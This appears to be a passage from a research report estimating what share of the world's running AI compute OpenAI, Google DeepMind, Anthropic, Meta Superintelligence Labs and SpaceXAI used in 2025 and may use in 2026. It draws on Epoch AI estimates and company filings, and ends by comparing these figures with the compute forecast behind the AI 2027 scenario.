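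These categories overlap in Google's advertising. Alphabet said it had used Gemini models to improve how its advertising system interprets searches, with almost one launch a month for two years. Epoch AI includes inference of DeepMind models but excludes the advertising system, and this work is part of both.

Meta's own chips will also be hard to divide cleanly between recommendation systems and generative AI. IEEE ComSoc reports that Meta designed the MTIA 300 for training recommendation systems and the MTIA 450 and 500 for running generative AI, but the MTIA 400 for both. Epoch AI's estimate excludes these chips. As Meta deploys more of them, they could take over recommendation work and free Nvidia chips for MSL. MSL's share of the Nvidia and AMD fleet would then rise even if Meta's overall priorities stayed the same.

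### Disclosures that would narrow the ranges

The most useful number Google could publish is the percentage of its running AI compute that DeepMind's research and models use, which would replace both uncertain shares in the formula. If it were 46%, the interval would shrink from 1.01–2.55 million H100e to about 1.2–2.1 million, and the remaining uncertainty would come from the size of the running fleet. For Meta, the equivalent number is the percentage of its running chips assigned to MSL. If it were 52%, the interval would shrink from 0.61–1.64 million H100e to about 0.8–1.3 million, provided the rented compute is close to its median. A power figure for either lab, like the one OpenAI published, would probably help about as much.

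Google almost certainly knows how much compute DeepMind uses. The newsletter ARPU reports that Pichai spends an hour each week reviewing how much compute each project and team uses. Alphabet may reveal more when it reports its fourth-quarter results. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion as cash flow stays deep red* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Ashkenazi said in October 2026 that more details on capital spending would follow then. A breakdown of spending would help only if it separated DeepMind from Google's other internal uses.

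## The shares at the end of 2025 and their margin of error

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 11% of the AI compute running worldwide, assuming a deployment lag of one quarter. The five frontier developers together were using about 38%. Each share is one division, which for OpenAI is:

$$\frac{1.743\ \text{million H100e}}{16\ \text{million H100e}} = 10.9\%$$

The table shows the same division for all five developers and three world totals: the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the 16 million running if the deployment lag was one quarter, and the 12 million running if it was two. Epoch AI has published ranges for some of these shares, but the percentages here come from dividing its estimates for each developer by its world totals.

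| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 million | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 million | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 million | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.635 million | 3.2% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
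| All five | 6.147 million | 31% | 38% | 51% |

The column for 16 million is the best guide, because a lag of about one quarter fits the evidence best. Shares of the sold stock are too low, because not all of those chips were running. The last column is too high for most developers even if the lag was two quarters, because the developers would then also have had less compute than the table shows.

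### The conclusion Epoch AI published in May 2026

Epoch AI reached similar results in May 2026, before it had published full models of each developer. It put OpenAI at 10% to 15% of running compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20%, and those two plus SpaceXAI at 20% to 30%. It used a simpler method for the labs inside Google and Meta. The two companies owned about a third of the world's AI compute, so if each lab had roughly half of its parent's chips, the labs together had about 15% of the total. This brings the share of all five developers to 35% to 45%, and Epoch AI concluded that they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

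The range for OpenAI and Anthropic together looks a little too narrow. Their later medians add up to 2.93 million H100e, which is 18% of 16 million but 24% of 12 million. OpenAI's range of 10% to 15% allows for a two-quarter lag, but the combined range apparently doesn't.

With a one-quarter lag, the five developers leave almost 10 million H100e for everyone else. Epoch AI doesn't fully break down this remainder, but suggests that much of it goes to smaller language model developers, to companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to AI for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. Some may also go to the internal labs of Microsoft and Amazon, whose size Epoch AI doesn't know.

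### OpenAI's share since 2023

The world totals below for earlier years are sums of the quarterly sales that Epoch AI published in January 2026, except that the number of Trainium2 chips is scaled down to match the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed.

| End of year | OpenAI (H100e) | World, sold | Share of sold | World, running after one quarter | Share of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
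| 2023 | 103,000 | 1.57 million | 6.6% | 1.04 million | 9.9% |
| 2024 | 384,000 | 6.7 million | 5.7% | 4.87 million | 7.9% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 20 million | 8.7% | 16 million | 10.9% |

On these figures OpenAI's share fell in 2024 and rose in 2025. The fall may not be real, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes the 2023 total too small and OpenAI's share of it too large. Epoch AI says that these companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own quarterly figures they account for about 22% of the compute sold in the first quarter of that year. If they also supplied 22% of the compute before then, the running total for 2023 would be about 1.33 million H100e and OpenAI's share would be 7.7%, almost the same as a year later. The 2023 share is also uncertain because OpenAI gave its capacity for that year as 0.2 GW, a rounded figure,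 and the true one could be up to a quarter higher or lower.

The rise in OpenAI's share during 2025 is more reliable than the shares themselves. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold that year, while the world's running stock grew about 3.3-fold. If OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to whole facilities rather than to computing equipment, they presumably do so in every year, so correcting for this would lower all three shares but leave the trend much the same.

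However, Epoch AI's estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending shows no rise in OpenAI's share. It gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, both about 10% of the running stock. The power-based estimate is more reliable, so OpenAI's share probably rose in 2025, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Combining the errors

Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. The widest range for OpenAI's share comes from pairing each end of that interval with the world total that makes the result more extreme:

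$$\frac{1.25}{16} = 7.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{2.19}{12} = 18.2\%$$

The share would be at either end of this range only if OpenAI's compute were near one end of its interval and the world total were at the opposite end of its own range, each of which is unlikely.

When errors are unrelated, the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root. OpenAI's interval extends about 27% either side of its midpoint, and the range from 12 million to 16 million extends about 14% either side of 14 million:

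$$\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.14^2} \approx 0.30$$

Dividing the midpoint of OpenAI's interval (1.72 million) by 14 million gives a share of about 12%. An error of 30% either way gives a range of roughly 9% to 16%. This range is only approximate because it treats 12 million to 16 million as a 90% interval, which Epoch AI has not claimed.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of OpenAI's own compute. Allowing for a further 10% error in the number of chips sold worldwide would raise the combined error only from 30% to 32%. Knowing the world total exactly would still leave an error of 27%. A clear statement from OpenAI of what its 1.9 GW covers would narrow the range more than a better count of the world's chips.

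The deployment lag makes a share of 18% even less likely. The world total could be as low as 12 million only if the lag was long, but a long lag would also lower the estimate for OpenAI, because fewer of its chips would be Blackwells.

Nvidia's sales show how large this effect is. Excluding models made for China, Blackwells accounted for 62% of the chips Nvidia sold in the year to September 2025, but only 40% in the year to June. With a two-quarter lag, the mix of chips OpenAI added during 2025 would resemble the mix Nvidia sold in the year to June. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would then provide about 1.61 million H100e instead of 1.74 million, and its share of 12 million would be about 13%. In Epoch AI's model, the lag could lower OpenAI's compute by as much as 17%, which would make the share 12%. Doubling the lag from one quarter to two therefore raises OpenAI's share by only one to three percentage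 points.

Mistakes in counting chips affect each developer differently. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the world total would be about 6.5% higher, because Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of it. OpenAI's estimate is based on electrical power and would stay the same, so its share would fall from 10.9% to 10.2%. Meta's fleet would be about 8% larger, since most of its chips are Nvidia's, and its lab's share would hardly change. If there were 10% more Google TPUs than estimated, DeepMind's share would rise from 9.9% to about 10.4%.

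### Whether the top five used more than half

The five developers' shares in the table add up to 51% of the world's running AI compute, but the calculation is inconsistent. It applies a two-quarter lag to the world's chips and a shorter one to Google's and Meta's, so the total doesn't establish that the five had a majority.

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's and Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute from the chips their parents bought, so the lag directly affects both. At the long end of its range, only about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025, compared with medians of 69% and 74%. Using the lower percentages, and leaving the labs' shares of their parents' compute unchanged, gives:

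$$\text{DeepMind:}\quad 4.98 \times 0.55 \times 0.46 \approx 1.26\ \text{million H100e}$$

$$\text{Meta's lab:}\quad 2.31 \times 0.62 \times 0.52 + 0.09 \approx 0.84\ \text{million H100e}$$

The 0.09 million is the compute that Meta rented. With these two changes, the total for all five developers falls from 6.15 million to 5.66 million H100e:

$$\frac{5.66}{12} \approx 47\%$$

Adjusting OpenAI's figure for its mix of chips as well, to 1.61 million H100e, would lower the total to about 46%. SpaceXAI's figure needs no adjustment because Epoch AI counts chips at sites that were already running.

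The five developers' estimates are also uncertain for reasons unrelated to the lag. If all five were at the top of their 90% intervals, together they would have 8.9 million H100e, or 55% of 16 million. Epoch AI is very unlikely to have underestimated every developer by that much. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the combined interval is roughly 5.0 million to 7.3 million H100e, or 31% to 45% of 16 million.

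Some of the errors may offset each other. For example, Anthropic rents chips from Google, so if it was using more of them than Epoch AI estimates, Google had fewer left for DeepMind.

With a one-quarter lag, the top five almost certainly used less than half of the world's AI compute. With a two-quarter lag, they quite possibly used more than half, because half of the running stock would be 6 million H100e, only 6% above the adjusted total. Epoch AI's "probably still under half" is consistent with both cases.

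### Who had the most

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the two contenders for the largest share at the end of 2025. Their medians differ by only 10%, and DeepMind's interval, from 1.01 million to 2.55 million H100e, contains all of OpenAI's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, OpenAI had about a 60% chance of being ahead. The evidence supports little more than Epoch AI's statement that OpenAI "may have had" the lead.

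The lag affects this comparison too. With a lag of two quarters, DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e and OpenAI would clearly lead with 1.45 million to 1.61 million. With a lag of half a quarter, about 87% of Google's chips would be running and DeepMind would have about 2.0 million. OpenAI's estimate would also rise, possibly to the same level.

The definition of used compute probably makes OpenAI and DeepMind look closer than they were. DeepMind's total includes the chips that run Gemini for Google Cloud's customers, while OpenAI's excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Including these chips would put OpenAI at about 2.2 million H100e, well above DeepMind's median. This would be a fairer comparison of how much of the world's compute goes to each lab's models, but not of how much research each lab could do.

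Either OpenAI or DeepMind could have been first, and the larger of two uncertain numbers tends to be above both medians. The best estimate for the leader is therefore slightly higher than the best estimate for OpenAI. Based on the published intervals, the leader probably had about 1.9 million H100e, or 12% of the running stock. If DeepMind was at the top of its interval, its share was about 16%.

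Anthropic's interval of 0.84 million to 1.72 million also overlaps with OpenAI's, but the overlap is misleading because the same error can move both estimates together, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains for chip owners. The main power figures for both developers come from OpenAI, which presumably measured them the same way. If both figures cover whole facilities, both estimates are too high, but OpenAI is still ahead. Meta Superintelligence Labs is less likely than DeepMind to be the leader because Meta had only about 1.7 million H100e running in total and needed much of that for recommendations.

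### Using a different yardstick

A developer's share could also change under a measure that gives memory or power consumption more weight than H100e does. Memory matters a great deal for agents because they may work through a long task in many steps and have to keep track of what they have done.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures agentic inference with an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit compute 2.6-fold. If the stock started the year with one unit of each, it gained 3.6 units of inference capacity and 1.6 units of compute:

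$$\frac{4.6 - 1}{2.6 - 1} = 2.25$$

Each H100e added during the year therefore provided about 2.25 times as much agentic inference as an H100e in the older stock, if the older chips' performance did not change.

OpenAI's share would be higher on this measure because its chips were newer than average. At the end of 2025, Blackwells provided just over 60% of its compute, compared with about 36% of the world's running stock. If each H100e of Blackwell compute was worth 2.25 times as much for agents as an H100e of any other chip, OpenAI's share would rise from 11% to about 13%. This is only a rough illustration, because Li's comparison covers a later period, in which Blackwells were already part of the older stock, and because other recent chips may also score well on the index. For example, Google's newer TPUs could raise DeepMind's share too.

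Measuring in electrical power, by contrast, makes OpenAI's share smaller than its share of compute, because its chips are more efficient than average. The chips sold by September 2025 have a combined power rating of about 10.5 GW, according to the Epoch AI data with the same Trainium2 correction. Including the rest of the servers and the networking equipment brings this to nearly 20 GW. OpenAI's 1.95 GW is about 10% of that.

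Changing the measure changes OpenAI's share by only one or two percentage points, much less than the uncertainty about how many chips it had. The effect could be larger for a developer with unusually old or new chips. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of the world's agentic inference capacity held by a fleet with no Blackwells would be about 30% smaller than its share of the world's H100e. Whether OpenAI or DeepMind came first could also depend on the measure, because their medians are so close.

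### Relying on one research group

Nearly every share in this section depends on Epoch AI, which estimated both the developers' compute and the world total. Its estimates use the same unit and compatible definitions. Dividing one group's estimate for a developer by another group's world total could easily compare rented chips with owned ones, or chips in operation with chips sold.

The disadvantage is that a shared mistake could go unnoticed. Epoch AI's published intervals cover only the inputs it chose to vary, so they don't account for errors it didn't anticipate.

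Epoch AI described Trainium as its least certain estimate, but in its January 2026 data it was still "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon's own figure was 1.4 million. Even a number that Epoch AI considered a safe minimum can be too high, so the true 90% ranges, especially for DeepMind and Meta's lab, are probably somewhat wider than the published ones.

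Few outside estimates are available for comparison. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that production in 2023 was around 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia that year add up to 1.1 million. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on Nvidia's revenue.

Company statements provide a stronger check, because they can set a rough upper limit on OpenAI's share without Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices or sales. Suppose that all of OpenAI's 1.9 GW ran GB200s, which provide about 1,211 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI would then have had 2.3 million H100e. The 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025 equal about 11.6 million H100e:

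$$\frac{2.3}{11.6} \approx 20\%$$

OpenAI's real share must have been well below this, because it was still using many older chips and the 11.6 million leaves out every TPU, Trainium and AMD chip. That count does include some Nvidia chips that were not yet running at the end of the year, but the omitted chips probably more than offset them.

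## Estimating the share for late 2026

The latest count of AI compute by developer, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, stops at the end of 2025. Since then, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the group has updated its chip-sales data (24 November) and analysed developers' spending (18 November), but neither shows how many chips each developer has. Without a new count, the simplest way to estimate a later share is to carry the old one forward:

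$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{growth of the developer's compute}}{\text{growth of the world's compute}}$$

OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Its compute had been growing roughly fourfold a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI thought another fourfold year was likely. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold or threefold in 2026, OpenAI's share at the end of the year is:

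$$11\% \times \frac{4}{2.6} \approx 17\% \qquad\qquad 11\% \times \frac{4}{3} \approx 15\%$$

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement. They show what follows if OpenAI repeats its past growth.

The growth figures for the developer and the world have to be in the same unit. If OpenAI went from 1.9 GW to 5 GW, its power would grow 2.6-fold, the same factor as the world's growth in H100e. OpenAI's share would still rise, because its new chips do more computation per watt than its old ones, so its H100e would grow more than 2.6-fold.

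### Power

Most forecasts of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2026 are 5 GW or more. Epoch AI cites third parties who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, reportedly said in August that both would pass 5 GW by the end of the year.

OpenAI's April memo to investors gave a much lower estimate for Anthropic, 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026, according to taekim. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's compute, and the memo also came before Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX in May. Colossus 1 alone would add about 0.35 GW at the wattages used earlier.

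To turn these forecasts into shares, suppose that all the new capacity consists of Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI puts its server power at 1,944 watts per chip. With 14% more for the other computing equipment, a GB300 needs about 2,216 watts, so a megawatt provides:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}216} \times 2.53 \approx 1{,}142\ \text{H100e}$$

The table adds this new compute to each developer's total for the end of 2025. It then divides the sum by 41 million H100e, the projected world stock running at the end of 2026 if the deployment lag is one quarter.

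| Capacity at the end of 2026 | H100e | Growth during 2026 | Share of 41 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 GW | 5.3 million | 3.0-fold | 13% |
| OpenAI, 6 GW | 6.4 million | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Anthropic, 3 GW | 3.0 million | 2.5-fold | 7% |
| Anthropic, 4 GW | 4.2 million | 3.5-fold | 10% |
| Anthropic, 5 GW | 5.3 million | 4.5-fold | 13% |

Fourfold growth looks slightly optimistic for OpenAI on this basis, because it would take about 6.5 GW. Epoch AI got to fourfold by combining 2.5- to 3-fold growth in power with more efficient chips. But even if power triples, fourfold growth would require OpenAI's whole fleet to average about 1,190 H100e per megawatt, nearly as much as a fleet of only GB200s. OpenAI still has many Hoppers, which lower the average. Rubin chips could raise it, but few are likely to be running by December.

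The figures for Anthropic are rougher, because it also uses Trainium chips, which do less computation per watt than the GB300, and TPUv7s, which do more.

### Spending

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has had to publish quarterly accounts. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and has amended it several times, including on 17 November with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The figures reported from these filings are mostly in dollars, so estimating capacity requires converting them.

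Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that the cost for the first nine months of the year rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies about $4.4 billion for the same months of 2025. Together with the half-year and full-year totals used earlier, these figures give the cost for each of the last five quarters:

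| Quarter | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $3.0 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $3.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion |

The cost therefore rose almost fivefold in a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds fourfold annual growth for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI over a longer period.

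Anthropic's capacity grew more slowly than its spending because it paid more for some of the new compute. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributes $5.0 billion of the third-quarter cost to short-term commitments. It says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The other $4.9 billion was only about 1.7 times the entire cost in the fourth quarter of 2025.

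Converting these costs into gigawatts requires a price. Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 fit this range, since $24 billion a year for 1.95 GW is about $12.3 million per megawatt. If Anthropic paid that price under its long contracts and twice as much for short-term compute, its average capacity in the third quarter was:

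$$\frac{4 \times \$4.9\ \text{billion}}{\$12.3\ \text{million}} + \frac{4 \times \$5.0\ \text{billion}}{\$24.6\ \text{million}} \approx 1{,}590 + 810 = 2{,}400\ \text{MW}$$

The doubled price is a guess. Across Patel's whole price range, the same calculation gives between 2 and 3 GW.

This makes 5 GW by the end of December look too high for Anthropic. It would have to double its capacity in the four and a half months after the middle of the third quarter, having added only about 70% in the previous seven and a half. Its committed payments for the fourth quarter don't suggest such a jump. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put the payments scheduled under longer-term commitments at $5.2 billion, excluding leases that had yet to start. Anthropic spent almost as much, $4.9 billion, outside its short-term deals in the third quarter. New leases and more short-term compute will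 add to the fourth-quarter figure, so 3 to 4 GW seems more likely, which is also the range OpenAI predicted in its memo.

OpenAI's planned spending supports a higher figure for OpenAI itself. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its spending started the year at a rate of $24 billion and grew steadily, it would have to reach about $89 billion a year by the end of December to total $50 billion. Rental prices had risen by around 30% by May, according to Epoch AI, so suppose that the added capacity costs $16 million per megawatt:

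$$\frac{\$89\ \text{billion} - \$24\ \text{billion}}{\$16\ \text{million}} \approx 4{,}100\ \text{MW}$$

Adding this to the 1.95 GW OpenAI already had gives about 6 GW, the top of the range of third-party estimates. This result is uncertain because the $50 billion was a plan. Spending $10 billion less would lower the result to about 4.3 GW, because a lower total for the year implies a much lower rate of spending in December.

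### Compute rented from SpaceX

Part of Anthropic's growth in 2026 came from chips that another frontier developer had been using. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. SpaceX reportedly also rents capacity to Google.

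A lease like this changes the developers' shares but not the world total. For example, if Anthropic had taken over the roughly 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, its compute would have risen from 1.19 million to 1.47 million H100e and its share from 7.4% to 9.2%. SpaceXAI's share would have fallen from 4.0% to 2.2%. The five frontier developers' combined share would have stayed at 38%.

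The SpaceX deal also shows why spending can be a poor guide to capacity. If the $1.25 billion a month paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be about $6 per H100e-hour, roughly four times the rate on long contracts in August 2025. The actual price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

Anthropic has since rented more compute. Forlini reports deals between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors describe two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. All of Anthropic's short-term compute cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, so SpaceX probably still had much of the capacity to deliver at the end of September. How much arrives by December is one of the main uncertainties in Anthropic's share.

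### Whether two labs take a third of new compute

In the August interview, Dylan Patel said that "about a third of the compute coming online" in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. He counted the two developers as the end customers even where other companies build the data centres and rent them out, so his claim is about the compute the developers use.

The power figures attributed to him seem to give a smaller share. If OpenAI grows from 1.9 GW to 5 GW and Anthropic from 1.4 GW to 5 GW, they add 6.7 GW between them. He reportedly put the whole industry's additions for the year at about 30 GW:

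$$\frac{3.1 + 3.6}{30} \approx 22\%$$

If the two labs added a third of the 30 GW, or 10 GW, they would have about 13.3 GW at the end of the year, or 6.6 GW each. Patel's 5 GW was a minimum, so part of the gap may be that he expected more. If each lab ended the year with 6 GW, the two would have added 8.7 GW, or 29% of the 30 GW.

The 30 GW may also measure something different from the labs' gigawatts. It could be the total power, including cooling and other building loads, for the chips added to the world's running stock during 2026. The projections used here show that stock growing from 16 million to 41 million H100e. At 1,142 H100e per megawatt, the additional 25 million need about 22 GW of IT power, or about 28 GW in total at the average ratio of 1.3, which is close to Patel's figure. Alternatively, the 30 GW could be the IT power of all the chips sold during the year, including those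 not yet installed. About 32 million H100e would need 28 GW, so this interpretation fits equally well.

Developers normally quote IT power for capacity that is already running, so 22 GW is the better denominator for them in either case:

$$\frac{6.7}{22} \approx 30\%$$

If OpenAI reaches 6 GW and Anthropic 3 to 4 GW, as their spending suggests, the two labs would add 5.7 to 6.7 GW, or 26% to 30% of the total. This is close enough to a third to make the claim credible. A figure for industry-wide additions in IT power, counting only chips that started running in 2026, would mostly settle whether the claim is right.

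A third of new compute is not a third of all compute. OpenAI and Anthropic started 2026 with 2.93 million H100e, or 18% of the running stock. If they receive a third of the 25 million H100e added during the year, they will end it with:

$$\frac{2.93 + 8.33}{41} \approx 27\%$$

### The leader's share and its uncertainty

A reasonable central estimate for OpenAI's share of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2026 is 15%, between the 13% implied by 5 GW and the 17% implied by fourfold growth.

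The uncertainty is larger than for 2025, because an estimate carried forward keeps the error in the old share and adds the error in the growth rates. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was uncertain by about 30% either way. The ratio of its growth to the world's could be as low as 1.0 (threefold growth for both) or as high as 1.54 (fourfold against 2.6-fold), which is about 21% either side of the midpoint. Combining the two as before gives:

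$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.21^2} \approx 0.37$$

That puts OpenAI's share between roughly 10% and 20%. Better figures for 2026 growth would narrow this range only a little, since most of the error comes from the starting point.

OpenAI is also more likely to be the leader than it was a year earlier. Anthropic would probably need at least 5 GW to catch up. Google DeepMind had about 10% of running compute at the end of 2025 and would need to grow about 3.9-fold to reach 15%. Google's chip supply doesn't seem to be growing that fast. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had about two and a half times the total computing power of those it shipped a year earlier, and some of them were for Anthropic. DeepMind could still be ahead if Google gave it a much larger share of Google's fleet, or if its 2025 compute was near the top of its estimated range.

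### Signed contracts and running chips

News about compute deals gives much larger figures than these because the deals cover capacity that suppliers will deliver over many years. In September 2026, The Information added up Anthropic's agreements since October 2025 and found at least 14.8 GW, on top of the 1 to 2 GW Anthropic had already secured. *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙) lists the main components: 11 GW from Amazon and Google, 2 GW of AMD chips, about 1 GW from Microsoft, at least 0.46 GW from the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale, and 0.4 GW at a site TeraWulf is developing in Kentucky. OpenAI plans to have 30 GW by 2030.

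These totals can't all be present capacity. If they were, and everything added since 2025 provided 1,142 H100e per megawatt, Anthropic would have about 18 million H100e (44% of the projected world stock at the end of 2026) and OpenAI about 34 million (82%). Together, the two companies would have more than the entire projected stock.

OpenAI did not have all of its 30 GW under contract. In April it told investors that it had identified over 8 GW, and a source told taekim that the company had "line of sight" on another 14 GW. The remaining 8 GW or so was only a target.

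Anthropic's agreements are firmer, but most of the capacity comes after 2026. Anthropic announced "up to" 5 GW from Amazon and 5 GW of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, according to the announcement as published by GIC, a Singaporean investment fund. Amazon was aiming to bring only about 1 GW of Trainium online for Anthropic in 2026, and Broadcom has also spoken of 1 GW of TPUs for the year.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Anthropic secures buildings before it chooses chips, so some of its contracted gigawatts are not yet tied to particular chips. Its signed leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion at the end of June 2026, while its quarterly compute cost grew by less than a factor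 of two.

The payment schedule gives a better idea of how much capacity is close to delivery. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion, about 8% of the total, falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Of the $213.8 billion in deals that depend on further conditions or that a party can still end, Anthropic expected to incur only $4.3 billion by September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

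Even commitments that Anthropic cannot avoid are a poor guide to its compute today. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If a data centre opens a year late, the commitment stays the same, but the capacity and the payments both arrive a year later. Quarterly spending is therefore a much better guide to a developer's present share than the value of its contracts, even after allowing for the high price of short-term compute.

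## The shares that scenarios give their leading lab

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI goes from unreliable assistants to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. Its leading developer, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI compute in the second half of 2027. In one of the two endings, the US government raises this share to 50% by having OpenBrain's rivals sell it their compute.

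The 20% comes from a compute forecast that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, published alongside the scenario in April 2025. Dean considered the projections of how many chips the industry would make and who would get them to be informed estimates that don't depend much on the rest of the story. They cover 2023 to 2027, so part of the forecast can now be compared with measurements.

### How the world total reaches 100 million H100e

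In the forecast for AI 2027, the world's AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Dean expected the computing power per unit of chip area to rise 1.35-fold a year, in line with a trend Epoch AI had measured, and the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold:

$$1.35 \times 1.65 \approx 2.2$$

The second factor depends on advanced packaging, which connects a processor to its memory, and on the supply of fast memory. Dean thought capacity for both would double each year but newer chips would be about 1.2 times as hard to make, which gives a factor of roughly 1.65 (2 divided by 1.2). Silicon wafers were not a constraint, because in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

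| Year | AI compute produced (H100e) | World total at the end of the year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million |

The 4 million for 2023 includes about 2 million H100e that Dean assumed existed before that year. Some later totals are slightly lower than the production figures imply, apparently because Dean assumed that chips last about four years and removed the oldest ones.

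### How the leader's share rises to between 15% and 20%

Dean estimated from OpenAI's reported costs that it had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or roughly 5% of the world total. The forecast then has the leading company's share growing about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the growth of the world total gives the growth of the company's own compute:

$$2.25 \times 1.5 \approx 3.4\text{-fold a year}$$

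The forecast gives a share for each period in which OpenBrain trains a new model. The last column below is that share multiplied by the world total for the period.

| Model | Training period | World total (H100e) | Leader's share | Leader's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 0.6 million |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 1.6 million |
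| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 5.3 million |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 9.6 million |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 14.4 million |

The forecast is not entirely consistent about how fast the share grows. Its summary has 1.5-fold a year, but the section on training runs has 1.4-fold. Starting from 5% at the end of 2024, three years of growth give:

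$$5\% \times 1.4^3 \approx 14\% \qquad\qquad 5\% \times 1.5^3 \approx 17\%$$

Reaching 20% would take growth of almost 1.6-fold a year. The scenario's 20% is at the top of Dean's range of 15% to 20%.

Dean had little data on the labs' past shares to extrapolate from. The rise comes mainly from the assumption that AI developers would soon earn tens of billions of dollars a year, which would persuade their cloud partners to build much more for them. Microsoft would expand quickly because of OpenAI, and Amazon because of Anthropic. Smaller cloud companies and buyers outside the United States would get a smaller share of the total.

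Dean also expected a lead to reinforce itself, since a company with better AI earns more money to spend on compute and can automate more of its research. The forecast calls this relatively uncertain and suggests reading its "leading AI company" as any of the top three.

### Who uses the compute at the end of 2027

Dean assumed that OpenAI would be the leader in order to work out everyone's share. The table compares these projections with the shares of the sold stock that the five American developers used at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

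| Developer | Dean's estimate, end of 2024 | Measured, end of 2025 | Dean's projection, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 8.7% | 20% |
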